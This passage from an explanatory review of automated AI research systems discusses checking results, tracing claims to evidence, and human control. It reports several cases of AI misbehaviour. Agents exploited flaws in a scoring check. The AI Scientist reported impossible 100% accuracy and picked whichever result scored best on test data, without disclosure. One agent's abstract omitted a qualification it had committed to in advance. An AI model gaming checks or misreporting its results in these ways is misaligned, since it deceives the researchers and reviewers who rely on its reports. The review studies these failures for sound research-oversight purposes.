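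The results also take time to check. A typical report presents three or four discoveries with about 25 claims each. At the 79.4% accuracy that experts found, 15 to 21 claims per report would be wrong, and the report doesn't identify them. Mitchener and colleagues think the interpretations are the weakest part because Kosmos tends to treat statistical significance as scientific value. Running it longer doesn't always help. For one of the seven discoveries they present, they found the results more coherent after 8 cycles than after 35, and they rewrote the titles and summaries before Kosmos produced the final report.

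### Why a reliable check permits more autonomy

Proof checkers are the most reliable checks that discovery systems use. These programs verify every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean.

| Check | What it establishes | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Score from a program | How well a candidate does on a chosen test | Luck, loopholes, or gains that disappear on other data |
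| Proof checker | That a theorem follows from its assumptions | The formal statement may not mean what people intended |
| Laboratory experiment | What happened under particular conditions | The effect may not occur in patients or in other laboratories |
| Expert reading | Whether a specialist finds the evidence convincing | Experts are slow, and they can overlook errors |

A search can produce thousands of bad candidates and still be useful if the check reliably rejects them. Suppose that one candidate in 1,000 is right and the check always accepts it. If the check also accepts 1% of the wrong ones, about ten wrong candidates get through for every right one, and a person has to examine them all. If it accepts only one wrong candidate in a million, about 99.9% of what gets through is right, and the system can run for weeks without anyone watching.

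In practice the error rate isn't fixed, because a system that optimizes a score also finds candidates that exploit the score's flaws. The weak-to-strong agents did this even though the correct labels were on another computer. A check that is good enough for occasional use by honest people may therefore be too weak for a long automated search.

Many machine learning questions can't be checked this well. A program can compute the calibration error of the student's ten networks exactly, but her question is whether label smoothing harms confidence estimates in general, and no program can try every dataset, network size and tuning method. Explanations are even harder to check, because a better score after a change doesn't show why the change helped. ScientistTwo's ablations address this for particular methods, but somebody has to decide which alternative explanations to test. Some questions are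 about models so large that nobody can afford to train them repeatedly, so researchers test small models and hope the result carries over.

### The 3SUM result

In mathematics, results can be checked almost perfectly, which makes it easier to see what else a paper contributes. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The textbook method takes time proportional to n² for a list of n numbers, and decades of work had made it only slightly faster. Theorists came to assume that no method could be substantially faster, and used this assumption to argue that many other problems were hard too.

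*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted the assumption with a method that takes on the order of n^1.9992 steps. It also refuted a similar assumption about finding the shortest paths between all pairs of points in a network, lowering the exponent from 3 to 2.9995. Both results come from one algorithm, which Claude discovered. The algorithm multiplies a tall, narrow table of numbers by a short, wide one when only a small share of the entries in the product matter. It uses a multiplication method from 1982 but skips the operations needed only for the other entries. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had previously tried similar approaches without success.

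This result differs from those of the other discovery systems because nobody had asked for it. An Anthropic employee was using an internal Claude model to investigate open problems in cryptography. The model's task was to verify and improve some constructions that are secure only if a problem related to 3SUM is hard. Instead, it found a faster algorithm for that problem. The session produced 16 million tokens without human input. AlphaEvolve needs a scoring function, and one that rewarded stronger constructions would have given this result no credit.

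Anthropic shared the algorithm with the two theorists in September 2026. They simplified the presentation and replaced one part of the argument with known results. They also added a version that can answer questions not known in advance, and worked out the consequences for many other problems. They used Claude to help with the writing, figures and checking. After they finished, Anthropic used an internal model to verify the main results in Lean.

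The algorithm existed before anyone planned the paper, so discovery was separate from writing. But the writing was also research, because it led to new theorems. It also explained why the result matters, which a Lean file doesn't do. For a list of a billion numbers, the ratio of n² to n^1.9992 is only about 1.017, so even if each step took equally long, the new method would save less than 2% of the time. The result matters because of its connections to other problems. Theorists had spent years proving that if 3SUM is hard then certain other problems are hard too, and some of the same proofs now turn one new algorithm into faster algorithms for a group of problems. The paper identifies these problems and the assumptions that survive. Other people could build on it quickly, and *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026) appeared the same month.

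This single success doesn't show how often similar sessions produce nothing. It also depended on two experts who knew the field well enough to see what the algorithm implied. If discovery systems begin to produce many such results, there may be too few experts to interpret them.

### Whether the paper should be the goal

The main argument for making a paper the goal is that writing one forces a system to make a complete case. It has to state its claim, compare it with earlier work and describe the method well enough for others to repeat it. Readers can then notice a missing baseline or a conclusion that goes too far. A log of 20 changes that made training faster is useful, but it contains no general claim to test. Wen and colleagues expect that systems that optimize only for outcomes will eventually produce ideas that people find hard to verify, and they worry that science would then be "merely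 hill-climbing." They suggest training the systems to make their ideas legible.

One argument against making a paper the main product is that a system can learn to write what looks like research without doing sound research. CycleResearcher's simulated reviewer scored its papers slightly above human preprints, although their results were invented. A manuscript also usually leaves out most failed attempts, whereas automated systems, as Wen and colleagues point out, record all of them by default. Some results don't need a paper at all. The natural product of autoresearch is a better training script, and writing eight pages about it would mostly create work for reviewers. A fixed plan to deliver a paper might also discourage useful detours. A system that had to finish a manuscript about better cryptographic constructions might never have pursued the 3SUM algorithm.

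Whether a system should aim first for a result or a paper probably depends on how the result can be checked. If a proof checker or a well-designed score can confirm results, it makes sense to search first and then write papers about the ones worth explaining. Much of machine learning has no such check, so other researchers need a written argument to judge the work. Good writing can also hide weak evidence most easily in these cases, so a system shouldn't choose its experiments to please a reviewer who sees only the manuscript.

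## Traceability: following a claim back to its evidence

When no score or proof checker can confirm a result, readers have to find and judge the evidence themselves. A paper is traceable if readers can follow each claim back to the data, code or source that supports it. Developers use "traceable" loosely, for anything from a reference list without invented papers to an experiment that anyone can repeat.

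### Four levels of traceability

| What holds | How to check it | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The cited work exists | Look it up in a database | It may not support the sentence that cites it |
| The source supports the sentence | Compare the sentence with the passage | The source may be mistaken |
| The number comes from recorded code and data | Follow it from the text to a results file, then to the script and the data | The script may compute the wrong thing |
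| The study gives the same result when rerun | Run the saved code on the saved data | A mistake in the code produces the same wrong result every time |

A paper can do well at one level of traceability and badly at another, for example when its experiments rerun perfectly but its references don't exist. ScientistTwo's integrity audit checked whether experiments reran and whether references existed, but not whether the cited papers supported the text.

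None of the levels establishes that a conclusion is right. Kosmos's reports, for example, contain inaccurate statements even though each statement has a citation.

"The same result" also needs care in machine learning, because training involves random numbers. If the student reruns her ten networks with the original random seeds, she should get almost exactly the same calibration errors. With new seeds the errors will differ a little, and she has to check whether the gap between the two training methods remains. The test with new seeds is more informative, because the original seeds would reproduce the gap even if it arose by chance.

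### Why a complete log isn't enough

Agents already leave very detailed logs, but Yin, Du and colleagues (2026) argue in *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* that even a log of every model call omits what a scientist most needs, the connection between a claim and its evidence. They distinguish a sentence's origin from its support. For example, a sentence in the final manuscript may come from an earlier draft, which explains its wording, but only the experiment can support it.

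Yin and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes that a new method improves accuracy by 4.2 percentage points, while the experiment log shows a smaller gain or none. An ordinary log contains both the claim and the result, but the claim is somewhere in a long model response and the result is in a file named in a tool's output. They propose giving the claim its own record, linked to the row of results it relies on. A checking program then compares the two values and adds its verdict, here "unsupported". A reviewer can search for all the unsupported claims in the final draft instead of reading thousands of log entries. Yin and colleagues add that such a record is "not a guarantee of truth", because the checker can be wrong.

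Experiment trackers, which automatically save the settings and results of each run, have the same gap. Ding and colleagues point out that a tracker may record everything accurately, but nothing forces anyone to compare the record with the paper. According to *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026), the formal standards for recording workflows have a similar limitation, since they show what a system ran but not which evidence supports each claim.

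### How data-to-paper links numbers to code

The data-to-paper system makes this comparison while it writes. *Autonomous LLM-driven research from data to human-verifiable research papers* introduced the system as a preprint in April 2024, and Ifargan, Hafner and Kishony (2024) published a longer version in *NEJM AI* that December. Their experiments used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, whose training data ended in September 2021, so the error rates are out of date. The linking method doesn't depend on a particular model.

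A run has 17 steps. The system explores the data, chooses a goal and checks it against the literature, plans statistical tests, writes and runs the analysis, builds tables, and then writes the paper section by section. If a person supplies the goal, the system skips the steps for choosing one.

Each step is a new conversation with the model. The program gives the model only the earlier outputs that the developers considered relevant, such as the finished tables when the model writes the results section. This reduces the irrelevant material that could lead to mistakes. The program can also check the numbers the model writes against the numbers it was given.

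The program first checks each product using ordinary rules rather than another model. For code, it checks the structure before running it, catches errors and warnings during the run, blocks some common misuses of statistical packages, and then checks that the output files contain the requested content. It sends the model a message about each problem, and the model tries again. In some steps, the model then reviews the product in a second conversation. A person can add comments after that.

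The program links the numbers in the results section as follows:

1. It records which lines of code produced each output file, and which file each table came from.
2. It gives every number in those products a label before the model receives them.
3. The model has to attach the matching label to each number it writes.
4. If the text needs a number that isn't in the tables, the model writes a formula using labeled numbers, with an explanation. The program does the arithmetic and lists the formula in an appendix.
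5. The program checks that every number has a link and that the link matches. If a value is missing, the model has to write "[unknown]", which ends the whole run.

Suppose a table gives a regression coefficient of 0.405 and the text reports an odds ratio of 1.50. A reader can click on 1.50 to see the formula exp(0.405), and from there go to the table, the output file and the lines of code that produced the coefficient. The links protect against invented and miscopied numbers, but not against numbers that are described wrongly, such as a correlation that the text calls an effect.

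### How reliable data-to-paper was

Ifargan and colleagues checked the papers by hand.

| Task | Papers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a question about a US health survey | 5 | 4 had no major errors |
| Choose a question about Twitter contacts among members of Congress | 5 | 4 had no major errors |
| Choose a question about coronavirus infections in health workers | 4 | Major mistakes in handling the data |
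| Repeat a published study of a change in newborn care | 10 | All analyses were correct, but 2 papers misinterpreted results |
| Repeat a published comparison of models that predict how deep to place a child's breathing tube | 10 | 90% had errors |
| The same comparison with fewer models | 10 for each of two narrower goals | 10% to 20% had errors |

Ifargan and colleagues conclude that the system is reliable in 80% to 90% of cases when the goal and data are simple. In the breathing-tube study, reliability fell quickly when the goal involved building and comparing more models, although the goals were otherwise almost identical. The infection data, added in the journal version, were harder because they came in two files with uneven time intervals, which the system merged or aggregated incorrectly.

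Short human comments made a large difference. With two or three one-sentence comments per run, usually on the code, all three papers on the full breathing-tube comparison were accurate. The infection data took about 15 comments. If comments had no effect and 90% of papers still had errors, the chance of three accurate papers would be one in a thousand. But if 30% still had errors, the chance would be about one in three, so three runs are too few to establish how reliable the system is with human help. The comments also have to come from somebody who knows the field.

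The small sample is another reason for caution, since 8 sound papers out of 10 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%. The developers also refined their descriptions of the datasets in pilot runs, and less detailed descriptions led to more errors. The papers written without human comments in these tests didn't have the links, which the developers added later. The error rates therefore measure how well the steps and checks worked, not how much the links help.

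The links might not have exposed the worst errors anyway. In all ten papers with self-chosen questions, the tables matched the analysis output. One of the two unsound papers had a correct analysis but drew conclusions that went beyond it, because the model had made up part of the goal at an early step. The other used a faulty analysis, and its links would have led correctly to the faulty code.

### How errors accumulate over many steps

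Checking each step matters because a long process can fail often even if every step is fairly reliable. Suppose that each of 17 steps succeeds 95% of the time and that the failures are independent, so that a failure at one step tells you nothing about the others. The chance that all of them succeed is

0.95^17 ≈ 0.42

or 42%. If checks repair four out of five failures, each step succeeds 99% of the time and the whole run succeeds 84% of the time. Working backward, 8 sound papers out of 10 would correspond to about 98.7% reliability per step.

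Real failures aren't independent. A model that misunderstands the dataset may choose a bad goal, write the wrong code and misinterpret the output, all in the same run. If all the failures happened together in the same 5% of runs, 95% of runs would succeed. The 42% is an illustration, not an estimate for any real system. Data-to-paper's failures were mainly in handling data and in statistics, which may be why a few comments on the code helped so much. Broader tasks also needed more rounds of automatic correction, so a high number of rounds could be a sign that a person should look more closely.

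### What pAI/MSc requires and what it can guarantee

The system pAI/MSc, which Abdelmoneum and colleagues released in March 2026, takes a looser approach to traceability. It starts from a hypothesis that a person supplies, usually in machine learning theory, and can combine proofs with experiments. Its 23 specialist agents work in six phases:

1. Three agents with different priorities debate the project. Another searches the literature, on the assumption that the central claim is already known, and tries to prove it.
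2. A planner divides the work into theory and experiments.
3. The two tracks proceed separately and exchange results only at set points. In earlier versions they shared everything, and each picked up the other's blind spots.
4. The system merges the results and decides whether to continue, do more work or rethink the project.
5. It checks that the theory and experiments are consistent, and goes back to the literature if they aren't.
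6. It writes, proofreads and reviews the paper, and returns it for revision if it fails the final check.

Each phase leaves files for the next one. With the basic file check on, a run must produce a literature review, a research plan, the division of work, an assessment of the results, a decision about follow-up and the paper itself. A stricter mode adds a map of the theorems, a revision log and a review report, among others. A file that links claims to their evidence is also listed, but is optional, whereas data-to-paper's linked mode stops a results section that contains an unlinked number.

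The internal reviewer can't give the paper more than 4 if any of these conditions holds:

- The introduction doesn't state a research question.
- The main conclusions don't point to evidence.
- The manuscript contains placeholders or unfinished sections.
- Important experimental results are missing.
- Formal claims have no proof sketch or record of verification.

The cap stops good prose from making up for missing content. But a paper can avoid all five conditions and still be wrong, for example if faulty code produced its complete results table.

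Abdelmoneum and colleagues are unusually clear about this. They list what the system can guarantee next to what it can't.

| It can guarantee | It can't guarantee |
|---|---|
| The same stages and rules in every run | The same content in every run |
| All the required files, in valid form | Correct science in those files |
| Explicit checks before a run counts as finished | Review scores that predict acceptance |
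| A record of spending | An exact forecast of the final bill |
| The ability to restart from a saved stage | The same output after a restart |
| Several points where a person can step in | Less need for human scientific judgment |

The left-hand column describes properties a program can check, while the right mostly describes what a reader cares about. Abdelmoneum and colleagues tell users to repeat at least one key experiment independently and spot-check citations before submitting a paper. They haven't yet measured how often the system's papers are correct.

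### Finding faults with and without the record

Files and logs don't make a paper correct, but they may help someone find out that it is wrong. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested this with four faults: choosing unsuitable benchmarks, letting test data leak into training, misusing metrics, and trying several methods on the test data but reporting only the best. They had Agent Laboratory and the template-free version of The AI Scientist look for a hidden rule for accepting or rejecting sequences of colored shapes, a task they invented so that the models couldn't have learned the answers in training.

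In one experiment, Luo and colleagues secretly reversed 20% or 30% of the test labels. Even a classifier that had learned the rule perfectly would score only about 80% or 70%. Neither system used the test data during training, but three of The AI Scientist's 20 runs reported 100% accuracy. The logs and code showed that the system had often used a small part of the data or generated its own, and some of the papers didn't mention this.

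In another experiment, Luo and colleagues had each system pick the best of five finished experiments. They then reversed the test scores, so that the experiment with the worst training and validation results had the best test score. The AI Scientist picked that one in 49% of 200 trials, up from none before the change. Agent Laboratory picked it in 10%, up from 1%. Readers couldn't tell how a system had chosen the winning experiment from a paper about that experiment alone, but they could from a log that includes the other four.

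To measure how much logs and code help in detecting faults, Luo and colleagues collected 200 projects for each fault, half with the fault and half without, so guessing would be right half the time. They then had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, check each project for the fault using either the paper alone or the paper with its logs and code.

| Fault | Accuracy from the paper alone | Accuracy with logs and code |
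|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misused metrics | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Reporting only the best result | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% |

With the record, the model found 78% of the faults instead of 47%, and raised false alarms for 30% of the sound projects instead of 44%. Its F1 score rose from 0.48 to 0.75.

The design may exaggerate the difference somewhat. Some faults were rare or absent in the systems' own work, so Luo and colleagues added them by hand. For data leakage, they changed the code and the logs, which may have left reviewers no sign of the fault in the paper. This is fairly realistic, though, since leaked test data is rarely visible in a paper. The results also don't separate the value of the logs from that of the code.

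A false alarm rate of 30% is too high for the model to decide anything by itself. If one paper in ten had a particular fault, only about 22% of the warnings would be right. A person could still use the warnings to decide where to look. A newer model would probably make fewer mistakes, but no model can find evidence that isn't in the manuscript.

### Reading the code and running it

Someone who has the code can read it or run it, and each method can miss faults that the other finds. If a script prints a calibration error of 2.1% without computing anything, running it will reproduce the published number, and only reading it will expose the problem. If the script is fine but the number in the paper came from an older version, the mismatch will show up only when someone runs the script.

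*Beyond the Text* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes ReAgent, an auditing system that lists a paper's claims with their datasets, settings and reported values, and looks for the code behind each one. It checks for methods missing from the code, methods that the program defines but never uses, invented datasets, and settings that differ from the paper. It then runs the experiments. It may repair a file path or install missing software, but it may not change the method, because it would then be testing a different study.

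Shen and colleagues started with 188 projects by AutoSOTA, the agent that tries to raise benchmark scores, and couldn't verify 92 of them, nearly half. They count these projects as unverifiable, not as wrong. In 79 cases the data or trained models weren't available, in 10 there was no code, and in 3 there was no report.

### A traceable answer to the wrong question

Suppose an agent investigates the student's question about label smoothing and produces a fully traceable paper. Every reference exists and supports its sentence, every number links to a line of code, and a rerun gives identical results. The paper reports that label smoothing lowered the networks' average confidence from 95% to 88%, and concludes that it harms their confidence estimates.

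But the question was whether the networks' confidence is accurate. If the networks are right 88% of the time with either method, those trained without label smoothing are overconfident by 7 percentage points on average and label smoothing removes that overconfidence, which points toward the opposite conclusion. None of the four levels of traceability would catch this error, because the links lead correctly to a measurement of how high the confidence is. A reader who knows what calibration means could catch it quickly, and the links would help by showing what the code measured.

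In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026), a coding agent running GPT-6.1 Sol chose its own questions and wrote five papers, mostly about environmental data. A separate reviewer, Claude Opus 5.5, reran the analysis behind each first draft and reproduced the numbers every time. It gave all five drafts the top score of 5 for verifiability, but only 2 or 3 for novelty and 2 for generality. It mainly criticized the questions and interpretations. For example, one study tested a correction to satellite data that had little to correct, so its negative result was largely predictable.

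The most serious problem was in a study of whether numerical summaries of satellite images help to match wetlands with similar water conditions. As a control, the agent had shuffled the summaries so that they no longer matched their locations. The shuffled data changed the results as much as the real data did, so the apparent benefit may have had nothing to do with the images. The agent had written a rule in advance that it would qualify its claim in this situation, but the draft's abstract left out the qualification. After the review, the agent changed the conclusion to say that it hadn't established a benefit.

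Every number in that draft could be reproduced, but the main claim was still unjustified. The record made the problem easier to find because it included both the control results and the rule. Fujimura notes that rerunning an agent's code is a weaker check than having someone independently rewrite the analysis, which could also expose mistakes in the code. Only AI models have reviewed the papers so far.

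### What traceability costs

Checking a paper against its record can be quick when the study is small. Fujimura's reviewer took between 20 and 73 minutes per paper, or about 7% of the time the agent had spent on the draft, for studies that ran on a laptop. FARS may have used around 400 GPU-hours per paper, and a full rerun could take nearly as long as the original experiments. For studies that large, it is more realistic to rerun one important experiment and trace the other numbers to the record.

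Links also have to be kept up to date. If the student discovers that she measured calibration on the wrong photographs and corrects the code, she has to update every table, figure and sentence that used the old results. Similarly, a research agent has to work out which of its earlier claims still hold after a correction. *AutoResearch* (2026), which describes a system unrelated to Karpathy's, treats this as a central problem. Good links make the affected sentences easy to find, but an outdated link can make an old number look verified.

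Storage depends mostly on how many trained models a system keeps. An image classifier with 25 million parameters takes up about 100 megabytes, so the student's ten networks need about one gigabyte. Saving all ten after each of 100 passes through the training data would take about 100 gigabytes. Fujimura limited each run to 10 gibibytes, which would rule that out. The final models are usually worth keeping, because nobody could verify many of the AutoSOTA projects when data or models were missing. Most intermediate versions can be deleted if the code and random seeds needed to recreate them are kept.

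Traceability's effect on an agent's freedom to search is harder to judge. data-to-paper can only test hypotheses on existing data, can't follow up on a surprising result, and produces tables but no figures. Its fixed steps make it easier to link claims to evidence, because they determine which table each section should draw on. But keeping a record doesn't require fixed steps. Fujimura's agent chose its own questions and methods while saving its plans, results and claims in files that it could add to but not rewrite. Yin and colleagues propose a format that also covers searches with many branches, including the rejected ones.

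Requiring checkable results may restrict an agent more than the record does. Fujimura's instructions favored questions that the agent could answer with recent technology and check against public data. The agent considered the same collection of satellite data in all five runs and used it in four, and the last two runs relied on the same wetlands inventory. Fujimura attributes this partly to how few well-documented public resources met the requirements. The wetland studies could measure agreement with an existing map, but could not check whether the map matched the water on the ground.

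## Human control and the decisions left to people

Fujimura's agent chose its own questions, but a person had told it what kind of problem to look for. The word "autonomous" doesn't show this division of labor. It is more informative to list the decisions in a research project and ask who makes each one:

- the research area
- the specific question
- the design, meaning the data, comparisons and measures
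- execution
- when to stop
- which outputs to show
- whether to submit a paper

Fujimura distinguishes three decisions (the area, the question and the outputs) and points out that in earlier demonstrations people still chose the area and the outputs. In some systems, the researcher also chooses the question. *Agent Laboratory* (Schmidgall, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a person supplies the idea and agents carry it out, with or without further guidance.

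| Decision | The AI Scientist (workshop papers) | Agent Laboratory (co-pilot mode) | pAI/MSc | Fujimura's agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research area | People | A person | A person | A person, in one or two sentences |
| Specific question | The system proposes, people filter | A person | A person | The agent |
| Design | The system | Agents plan, a person reviews | Agents plan, a person may redirect them | The agent, after another model's critique |
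| Execution | The system | Agents, though a person can order a repeat | Agents | The agent |
| When to stop | The system, within preset limits | A person, after each subtask | The system, within preset limits, or it asks a person | The agent, within a 12-hour limit |
| Which outputs to show | People | People | People | Nobody, because a rule fixed in advance covers every run |
| Whether to submit | People | People | People | A person |

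All four systems run the experiments, but they differ most in who chooses the question and who chooses the outputs. The system can also partly choose the research area. For example, FARS wrote most of its papers on topics that people hadn't given it.

### In, on and out of the loop

The usual terms for human control describe a person's role during a run. They are easiest to tell apart by what happens if the person does nothing. Suppose an agent finishes planning the student's calibration study at 11 p.m., while she is asleep.

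- With a human in the loop, the agent waits for her approval, and in the morning it still hasn't trained any networks.
- With a human on the loop, the agent starts training. If she wakes up at 2 a.m. and sees a mistake in the plan, she can stop it.
- With a human out of the loop, the agent starts training and she can't step in until it delivers the paper.

One system can combine these positions. In pAI/MSc, a person is mostly on the loop. They can send instructions during a run, add files or restart the system from an earlier stage, but it doesn't wait for them to do so. Earlier versions kept working long after the results were good enough, and sometimes made them worse, so the current version is supposed to stop and ask for direction when it judges that more work would add little. This puts a person in the loop at that point. Fujimura's agent ran with people out of the loop for all research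 decisions. Any request for permission would have gone to a person, but the agent made none.

Readers cannot tell from these terms how much a person did. If nobody watches an on-the-loop run, it gets no more human judgment than an out-of-the-loop run. The number and content of the interventions are more informative than the label.

### Agent Laboratory with and without a person

Agent Laboratory works in three phases. In the literature review, an agent searches for papers and collects summaries or full texts. In the experimentation phase, agents discuss a plan, prepare the data, run the experiments and interpret the results. A language model scores each version of the experiment code from 0 to 1 by how well the code and its output match the plan. In the report-writing phase, agents draft a paper and three simulated reviewers comment on it. One of the agents then decides whether to finish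 or return to an earlier task.

In autonomous mode, a person supplies only the idea. In co-pilot mode, the system stops after each subtask so the person can approve the work or ask for another attempt, with notes such as a paper to include or a technique to try. Schmidgall and colleagues list seven subtasks, so a person may have to make seven of these decisions in a run. The agents' own work takes about an hour with o1-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024.

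Schmidgall and colleagues first had the system write 15 papers in autonomous mode, using each of three 2024 models on the same five questions. Ten doctoral students reviewed three papers each. Other researchers then used co-pilot mode to write one paper on a topic of their own and one on a question from the list, with o1-mini for everything except the literature review. Outside researchers scored the co-pilot papers on the same NeurIPS-style criteria.

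| Criterion | Autonomous, average of three models | Co-pilot | Reported change | Change from o1-mini's autonomous papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2.0 | 2.75 | +0.75 | +0.45 |
| Soundness (out of 4) | 1.9 | 2.38 | +0.48 | about +0.6 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 2.4 | 2.63 | +0.23 | +0.53 |
| Presentation (out of 4) | 2.5 | 2.88 | +0.33 | +0.48 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2.3 | 2.25 | −0.05 | +0.05 |
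| Contribution (out of 4) | 2.1 | 2.13 | +0.03 | −0.07 |
| Overall (out of 10) | 3.8 | 4.38 | +0.58 | +0.58 |

The reported changes compare co-pilot papers written with o1-mini to autonomous papers written with three different models. The last column is a fairer comparison because it uses only o1-mini's autonomous papers. In both comparisons, the papers became sounder and clearer with human feedback, but hardly more significant. Their scores also stayed well below 5.85, the average for accepted NeurIPS 2024 papers.

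Schmidgall and colleagues suggest that people put much of their effort into making the papers presentable. That can't be the whole explanation, since quality and soundness improved most in their figures. A simpler explanation is that a person at a checkpoint can ask for a better experiment, but the question is already fixed by then. Letting researchers pick their own topics didn't help either. Outside reviewers gave those papers 4.25, compared with 4.5 for papers on listed questions.

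The study is too small to support firm conclusions. The averages for each kind of topic are all multiples of a quarter point, which suggests that the study included only four researchers and eight co-pilot papers.

The researchers who had guided the system rated the quality of its experiments at 2.38 out of 5, while the students, who had only read its papers, gave the experiments in o1-mini's autonomous papers 3.2. Schmidgall and colleagues attribute the researchers' lower rating to how hard it was to get the agents to do exactly what the researchers had in mind. People with a plan also notice departures from it, so the lower rating doesn't show that guidance made the experiments worse.

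A person at a checkpoint shouldn't rely on the system's own assessment, because the automated reviewer gave the autonomous papers an average score of 6.1, while the human reviewers gave them 3.8.

*AgentRxiv* (2025), in which copies of Agent Laboratory share their papers, used only the autonomous mode, so its results can't show what people would have added.

### How one sentence can change the topic

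The instructions a person gives the agent before a run starts may matter more than any of the seven checkpoints. Fujimura developed the question-choosing agent over 13 runs and revised its instructions between them. The table shows five of these runs.

| Run and model | What the instructions set as the area | Candidate questions | Study the agent chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, GPT-6 Sol | Nothing | 2 of 2 about mathematics | A version of the birthday problem |
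| 4, Claude Opus 5.5 | Computer science, with extra credit for "AI-era problems" | 9 of 16 about AI or tools for AI agents | Errors in the editing tools of coding agents |
| 6, Claude Opus 5.5 | Computer science, for readers who are future research agents | 16 of 19 about AI behavior or research practice | Whether agents check less when results support their hypothesis |
| 10, GPT-6.1 Sol | Computer science, for researchers and practitioners in the field | 9 of 15 about computer systems | Savings from caching in workflows |
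| 11, GPT-6.1 Sol | No field, but a hint to study societal problems with open data | 14 of 15 about society | Monitoring of PFAS, a group of pollutants, in drinking water |

The most useful comparison is between runs 10 and 11, which used the same model in the same environment. Fujimura removed the field and added a one-sentence hint, and the agent switched topics from caching to drinking water. None of its new candidates matched any from the two previous runs.

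Even this wasn't a controlled experiment, because the new instructions also named different readers and told the agent not to take its topics from the limits on its own run. Fujimura had added that rule because 7 of the 15 candidates in run 10 were about storage, compression and similar constraints, which the agent seemed to have taken from its working conditions. Fujimura also classified the candidates, and never tried removing the field without adding the hint. The topic shifted along with the instructions, but the runs don't show how much of the shift came from that one sentence.

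### Five runs without research advice

For the evaluation, Fujimura chose the research area, which was a new technology applied to a societal problem. The agent first wrote down three obvious questions. It then listed at least six technologies that became possible around 2024 or later, and looked for people outside computer science who could now make a judgment they couldn't make before. This produced 15 to 17 candidate questions per run. The agent discarded those that failed its checks, for example because no public data could confirm the answer, and sent its top five to GPT-6 Astra for criticism.

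The critic changed the agent's study design every time, but never its choice of question. In a study of crop diversity in Switzerland, the agent had planned to calibrate and validate its estimates with the same map. Errors in the map would have affected both steps, so after the critique the agent used farmers' declarations instead. Each critique cost about $2.

People gave no research advice during the five runs. A person set up an access key and opened a terminal. A second agent sent 14 fixed messages to resume work after interruptions and passed on five reviews. People exercised most of their control through the instructions, which ran to about 7,300 words, plus 2,400 on how to choose a question. All five runs produced a finished paper. Two outside AI models, which read only the papers, judged most of them workshop level and the rest borderline, but neither clearly recommended any paper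 for a main conference.

Fujimura also pre-registered the evaluation, fixing the plan before seeing the results, to keep people from choosing which results to show. The plan was to report five runs after a pilot, whatever they produced. After seeing the results of three of the five, Fujimura decided to count the pilot as the first run and skip the fifth planned run. The pilot had used the same instructions, models and settings, and Fujimura reports the change as a deviation.

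The change probably didn't make the papers look better. The pilot's paper got the lowest average score from one outside model and tied for the lowest from the other. But the change could have affected the claim that every run finished. Two of the reported runs met the 12-hour deadline with less than 20 minutes to spare, and the skipped run might have missed it.

### What selection hides

Most developers don't commit to reporting every run, so people can add a lot of judgment after a system has finished. For the workshop submissions, The AI Scientist's developers filtered its outputs by hand at each stage. They chose three papers based on whether the idea fit the workshop, whether the code ran and correctly implemented the idea, and whether the formatting was right. Nobody edited the chosen papers. Three of the developers list among their contributions that they read many generated papers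 to select the submissions.

Yamada and colleagues reply that without the filtering the same papers would still have existed, along with others and at a greater total cost. That is true, and it supports their claim that the system can write a paper that passes a workshop's review, but it doesn't show how often the system does so. The accepted paper was one of 24 write-ups of the same idea. If all 24 would have passed, the selection added nothing, but if only that one would have, the success rate was about 4% and finding it was an important human contribution. The workshop's reviewers saw only one of the 24, so their scores can't distinguish between these cases.

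The selection wasn't a reliable check on the science either, because the accepted paper met the developers' criterion of correctly implemented code despite having serious errors.

*Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) gives a better idea of the success rate. The system's developers generated about ten ideas for each starting paper. They rejected some themselves, others failed to beat the baseline, and one succeeded.

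A person's choices can also differ a lot from a model's. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), an expert re-ranked ideas generated by a language model, and only about a third of the 49 ideas the expert chose were also among the AI ranker's top choices. Using only the AI ranker would have produced a mostly different set of ideas, though not necessarily a worse one.

### The argument for fewer interventions

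One view is that people should intervene in a run as little as possible. The argument has three premises:

1. Researchers' attention is scarce.
2. Agents do the routine work of research well.
3. Interventions add little to the result.

Abdelmoneum and colleagues want pAI/MSc to turn a strong hypothesis into a serious paper with at most ten human interventions, compared with the roughly 1,000 prompts they say this often takes with general AI tools. They treat high quality as a requirement and only then try to reduce the human effort.

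The first premise is true, but the number of interventions is a poor measure of how much attention a person gives. Asking for another dataset takes a minute, while checking the code may take an afternoon. Counting only interventions during a run also leaves out the work before and after it. Fujimura's runs needed no research advice, but they followed 13 rounds of revising the instructions. A person who skips an hour of checking may also leave reviewers to spend several hours on a bad paper.

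The second premise has become more plausible as models have improved. With 2024 models, Agent Laboratory failed to complete its literature review in 20% to 40% of runs, and sometimes finished with experiments in which every method had 0% accuracy. In Fujimura's 2026 runs, the agent completed all its studies and a reviewer could reproduce the numbers, although the agent had chosen its questions partly because they were feasible. Agents can still write working code that addresses the wrong question, and they can drift from their instructions over a long run. The premise also covers only routine work. Abdelmoneum and colleagues found agents surprisingly good at organizing a project and proofreading, but think people are still needed to judge novelty, choose strong baselines and interpret experiments.

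The third premise is the weakest. Agent Laboratory's results support it for significance and contribution, which barely changed, but not for soundness. A few short comments also seemed to make data-to-paper's papers much more accurate, and one sentence in Fujimura's instructions may have changed the subject of a study. Many interventions probably add little, but a few seem to matter a lot, so the average effect is a bad guide to which ones to drop.

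### Control at a few important points

The alternative is to keep people involved at a few points where their judgment is worth the most. As a rough rule, a check is worth doing if

p × q × L > c

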